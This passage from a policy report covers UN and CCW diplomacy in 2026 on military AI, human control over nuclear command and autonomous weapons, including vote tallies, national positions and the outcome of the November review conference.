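The participants reached no consensus on any of these options, though most agreed that further consultations would be useful. This is a modest result for three days of talks, and it partly confirms Russia's earlier warning that governments would restate familiar positions. Russia's opposition might have prevented a consensus body from recommending a ban, but it did not prevent the other participants in these talks from discussing one.

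### What the two kinds of meeting can do about nuclear command

Unlike the Geneva exchange, a review conference can produce a joint commitment from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, and such a commitment can have effects long afterwards. Russia's 2026 assurance on human involvement appeared in a report of the kind that the 2010 review conference, the last to reach consensus, had asked all parties to submit. The reporting practice therefore led Russia to make a statement that it would apparently not accept as agreed text.

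The drawback is that one government can remove a sentence that all the others support, or a dispute about another subject can prevent the adoption of the entire document. Both risks were present in New York. The commitment would also not have included India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

All four could attend the Geneva exchange as UN members. The exchange was also better suited to detailed questions about how people work with software, because delegations could hear from experts without defending a draft line by line. A government could have explained there how its analysts check a missile warning without accepting an obligation. But the format gave governments no reason to do so, and nuclear-armed states could easily stay away, as the United States did.

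The NPT parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028, while the General Assembly meets every autumn. In Geneva, the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the months before the Assembly's 2026 session to work out what follow-up they wanted.

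## The First Committee and the autonomous weapons conference, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 governments could take military AI and AI in nuclear command further than they had in Geneva, by following up the First Committee's 2025 resolutions on both. In November the parties to the CCW held their review conference, where they had to decide what would follow the expert group on autonomous weapons. The conference's outcome is well documented, but there is little record of what the committee did about its two AI subjects.

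### No record of a new vote

The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on the committee's agenda in resolution 80/23 (RSIS, 2026). UNODA also had to give the committee a written summary of the Geneva exchange, which delegations could have used in drafting a new text on military AI. As of early December, no record has turned up of a new draft on either subject, a committee vote or a decision by the full Assembly, though governments may still have made proposals.

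Without a text or a vote, we cannot tell whether any nuclear-armed state changed its 2025 position. It is also unclear whether Mexico and its co-sponsors tried to satisfy their critics, for example by widening the resolution's scope or saying more about the benefits of AI. If they did skip a year, they had not necessarily given up. The American delegate had asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to propose them less often, and a pause would have given Mexico time to talk to the governments that abstained.

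Governments did vote on several related drafts:

| Subject | Committee | Result (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | First | No record found |
| AI in nuclear command | First | No record found |
| Autonomous weapons | First | 163 in favour, other figures not found |
| Elimination of nuclear weapons (Japan's draft) | First | 150–7–25 |
| Non-military AI (Russia's draft) | Second | 79–57–47 |

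The figure of 163 votes for the autonomous weapons resolution comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2025 the committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). That resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The seven extra votes in 2026 could reflect better attendance as easily as changes in states' positions.

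On 27 October the committee approved Japan's annual resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons, which calls on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to take part in disarmament negotiations. The United States and France abstained, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among the seven opponents, according to Jiji Press (2026). The United States and France had voted against Mexico's draft on AI in nuclear command in 2025. They apparently objected less to a general reminder of their disarmament duties than to a demand about how they run their command systems.

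UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) reports that the Japanese text also denies North Korea recognition as a state possessing nuclear weapons. This suggests it would be hard to word any new resolution on human control so that it clearly covers North Korea. Resolution 80/23 urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish assurances, but it is unclear whether that term includes North Korea. Many governments would refuse to resolve this by calling North Korea a nuclear-weapon State, even though its law on automatic strikes gives other countries a strong reason to want an assurance from it.

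### What Russia accepts at the UN

The Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on AI on 25 November. The result in the table comes from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42 abstentions instead of 47. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea wrote the draft with Russia and expressly excluded military uses. They called for wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising it. The United States and the European Union objected. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, accused Western governments of using "various tricks" to delay important decisions.

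Russia was therefore willing to have the Assembly endorse a UN role in civilian AI, after twice voting against its resolutions on military AI. On cybersecurity, where the UN's new permanent mechanism works by consensus, Russia proposed a draft in the First Committee's 2026 session that favoured a legally binding treaty based on national sovereignty, according to PressAfrik. Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control from outside a mechanism it could not control from inside. France called Russia's conduct incompatible with the principles it preaches in that forum, and Russia replied that its wording was neutral.

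These drafts suggest that Russia is willing to use binding law and majority votes at the UN when it expects a result it likes, so its opposition to rules on military AI is hard to explain as a general objection to either. Its procedural complaints about the military AI resolutions may be sincere, but addressing them would probably not win its support.

### The October debate on human control

India raised AI in nuclear command again on 19 October, during the committee's debate on nuclear weapons. Manish Tewari, the member of parliament who delivered India's statement, said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times (2026). The newspaper also says India insisted on "human-in-the-loop" control, but that phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase, not a quotation from Tewari.

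The quoted principle is almost the same as the one in India's explanation of vote a year earlier. India was then explaining its abstention, whereas this time it raised the principle in a general statement about its nuclear policy. That makes the position look more settled, but it still covers only the decision.

In the same statement, India reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first or against states that do not have them, and said it was ready to turn these policies into multilateral legal arrangements. Tewari's reported remarks contain no similar offer on human control. The two subjects are connected because a state that has promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation must first know that it has been attacked. If faulty software reported a nuclear strike that had not happened, India's leaders could break their no-first-use promise while believing they were keeping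 it. The danger would be small if they waited for a confirmed explosion, and much greater if they acted on a warning.

India also restated its call for de-alerting, which means keeping nuclear weapons in a condition where forces cannot launch them immediately. It has promoted this since 1998 through its resolution on reducing nuclear danger. De-alerting might do more for human control than any wording about who decides to launch, because a delay of several hours built into the weapons themselves would leave time to check other sensors and consult other people. It would not help if only one side adopted it and feared losing its weapons in a first strike, which is one reason nuclear-armed states have resisted it.

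The European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement both insisted on human control when delegations discussed AI in weapon systems. Their statements are a poor guide to how their members would vote on nuclear command, since members of both groups split over the 2025 resolution on that subject. A group can agree that people should control weapons as long as its statement does not specify which systems this covers or what a government must publish about them.

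Pakistan's delegate pointed out that armed forces were using AI to identify targets in ongoing wars, and warned that without human control the technology could make difficult problems worse. The warning fits Pakistan's complaint in 2025 that the resolution on nuclear command ignored AI in conventional forces.

The United States still held that the UN is the wrong place for this debate. According to PressAfrik, its objection applied to "superintelligence in the military domain". The United States had also declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which governments negotiated outside the UN, so the choice of forum cannot be its only reservation.

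### A definition in September, no negotiations in November

On 5 September, before their review conference, the parties to the CCW agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report carried in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister of the Netherlands, which had overseen the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed. The same number of states have ratified the treaty, so the figure probably means that no party blocked the text, and it is a poor measure of how many actively wanted it.

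The text was not public when Berendsen announced it, so outsiders could not see how the parties had settled their old disputes over the definition. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on arms policy, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of treaty negotiations.

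Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations. They wanted rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico had also sponsored the resolution on nuclear command. On the eve of the meeting, Rojas (2026) reported in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that most countries favoured regulation, and Africanews later put the number at around 100. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

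The proposal failed. When the week-long conference ended on Saturday, 21 November, the parties had agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé (2026). Africanews describes the decision as a weakened pledge to hold further discussions.

Both descriptions are defensible. The expert group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements" of an instrument. Working on an agreement sounds like a step beyond that, and there is now a target year. But the agreement is only "possible", so the parties can still decide in 2028 that there should be none, and they did not promise that its rules would be binding. A government that opposes a treaty can take part for two years without accepting that a treaty is the aim.

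Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be half full or half empty. She recalled that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding instrument "negotiated and even concluded" before the end of 2026, but he will leave office at the end of the year without one. She also regretted that the conference had not reviewed how states were implementing the existing treaty, which she thought especially important at a time of growing conflict.

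Campaigners were harsher. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the parties had put the problem off for another two years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that they had settled for talking about it for a fourteenth year. Activists believe that armed drones able to attack by themselves have already appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. The delay matters because rules are easier to agree while few armed forces depend on a weapon, and by 2028 more governments may have bought such drones and built their tactics around them.

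The consensus rule explains much of the outcome. A majority of 100 could have opened negotiations in the General Assembly, but in the CCW the same majority could get only what the United States, Russia and Israel would accept. The rule is usually defended on the grounds that it brings in the military powers, but that defence depends on states eventually reaching an agreement. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, complained that technology moves faster than diplomacy and that "diplomats are very slow".

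### What the conference implies for nuclear command

Any agreement on autonomous weapons would probably have almost no direct effect on nuclear command. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, and the September text defines weapons, while most AI in nuclear command would be used to warn, analyse or plan, not to attack. The agreement's treatment of human control could still influence the nuclear debate, where many terms come from discussions of autonomous weapons. A definition of what a person must know and be able to do before an attack would be more useful to that debate than the phrase "human control" alone.

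The conference also tests an argument that governments have used in both debates. In 2023 the State Department said it was too early to negotiate on autonomous weapons because states did not agree on which weapons they meant. By September 2026 states had agreed on a text, yet the United States still opposed new rules in November. The lack of a definition was evidently not the only obstacle, although the agreed definition may be too vague to have removed the problem, and the US administration had changed since 2023.

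Russia and India made a similar argument about the resolution on nuclear command, saying that states had no common understanding of its main concepts. They had a point, but the experience of the CCW suggests that agreeing on the concepts would not be enough to win their support for new commitments. None of the four states that campaigners named as opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty had voted for the nuclear resolution.

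A consensus among the nine nuclear-armed states would probably be narrow. China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have now said publicly, in different words, that people make or should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the other two, Israel has made no such statement, and North Korea has its law on automatic strikes. The seven agree on much less about the work before and after the decision. If each of them could block a text, the text would most likely repeat the Lima sentence and leave out warning and planning.

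Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can get around a veto by negotiating elsewhere without the opponents, as the governments that wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons did. Such a treaty could still affect how wars are fought, because many governments that joined it would otherwise be able to buy or build the weapons. The same approach would achieve far less for nuclear command, because only nine governments have nuclear command systems, and a treaty that none of them joined would not regulate any of those systems.

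Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, is more hopeful about what countries without nuclear weapons can do. He writes that Latin America is pushing to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. This is a stricter aim than that of the text Mexico and its partners put to the Assembly, which accepted AI in nuclear command as long as people kept control of it. Anduiza also considers the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, a viable alternative to today's weakening nuclear order.

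The Treaty of Tlatelolco is an encouraging precedent because it shows that a regional rule can spread. More than 20 countries signed it at first, and every country in the region eventually joined. But its parties gave up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons themselves. They have no nuclear command systems, so they can only persuade other states to keep AI out of theirs. The treaty's second protocol is a closer parallel. In it, the five NPT nuclear-weapon states promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries in the zone. They could make that promise without changing how their forces worked, whereas a ban on AI in nuclear command would require far more of them.

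### The prohibition treaty, Washington and Beijing, and Nairobi

The parties to the TPNW had scheduled their first review conference for November 2026. We found no account of whether they discussed AI there. They had reason to, since all six governments that first submitted the 2025 resolution on nuclear command belong to the treaty. They could cite AI as another reason to eliminate nuclear weapons, or demand human control until then, but neither statement would bind a nuclear-armed state. India told the First Committee in October that the treaty imposes no direct obligations on it.

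The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it is unclear whether it includes nuclear command. They can start from the Lima sentence and the vaguer understanding reached in Shenzhen. Their statements at the UN that month were less promising. At a Security Council meeting, according to CNews, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said the opposing position would help some major powers preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

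This dispute is mainly about who should govern AI and who should lead in it. Keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch would not put either country behind, so they could discuss it without first settling the rest. Early warning would be harder to discuss. To reassure each other, the two governments would have to explain how they check their software's warnings, and each might worry that the other would use the explanation to find a weakness.

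The next meeting open to a wider group of states is the REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. PressAfrik describes it as the next gathering for countries that want international regulation, though REAIM's texts have all been voluntary.

Kenya will have to decide whether to mention nuclear weapons in the outcome document again. If it revived the Seoul sentence, the Latin American and Caribbean governments would object again, and China would probably not endorse the text. A sentence limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons would match what seven nuclear-armed states have already said, but it would be weaker than the Seoul wording.

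There is also little time to consult, and governments had cited late drafts as one reason for not endorsing earlier texts. The regional consultations of 2024 took about three and a half months. If Kenya began a round of that length in December 2026, the round would end shortly before the summit.
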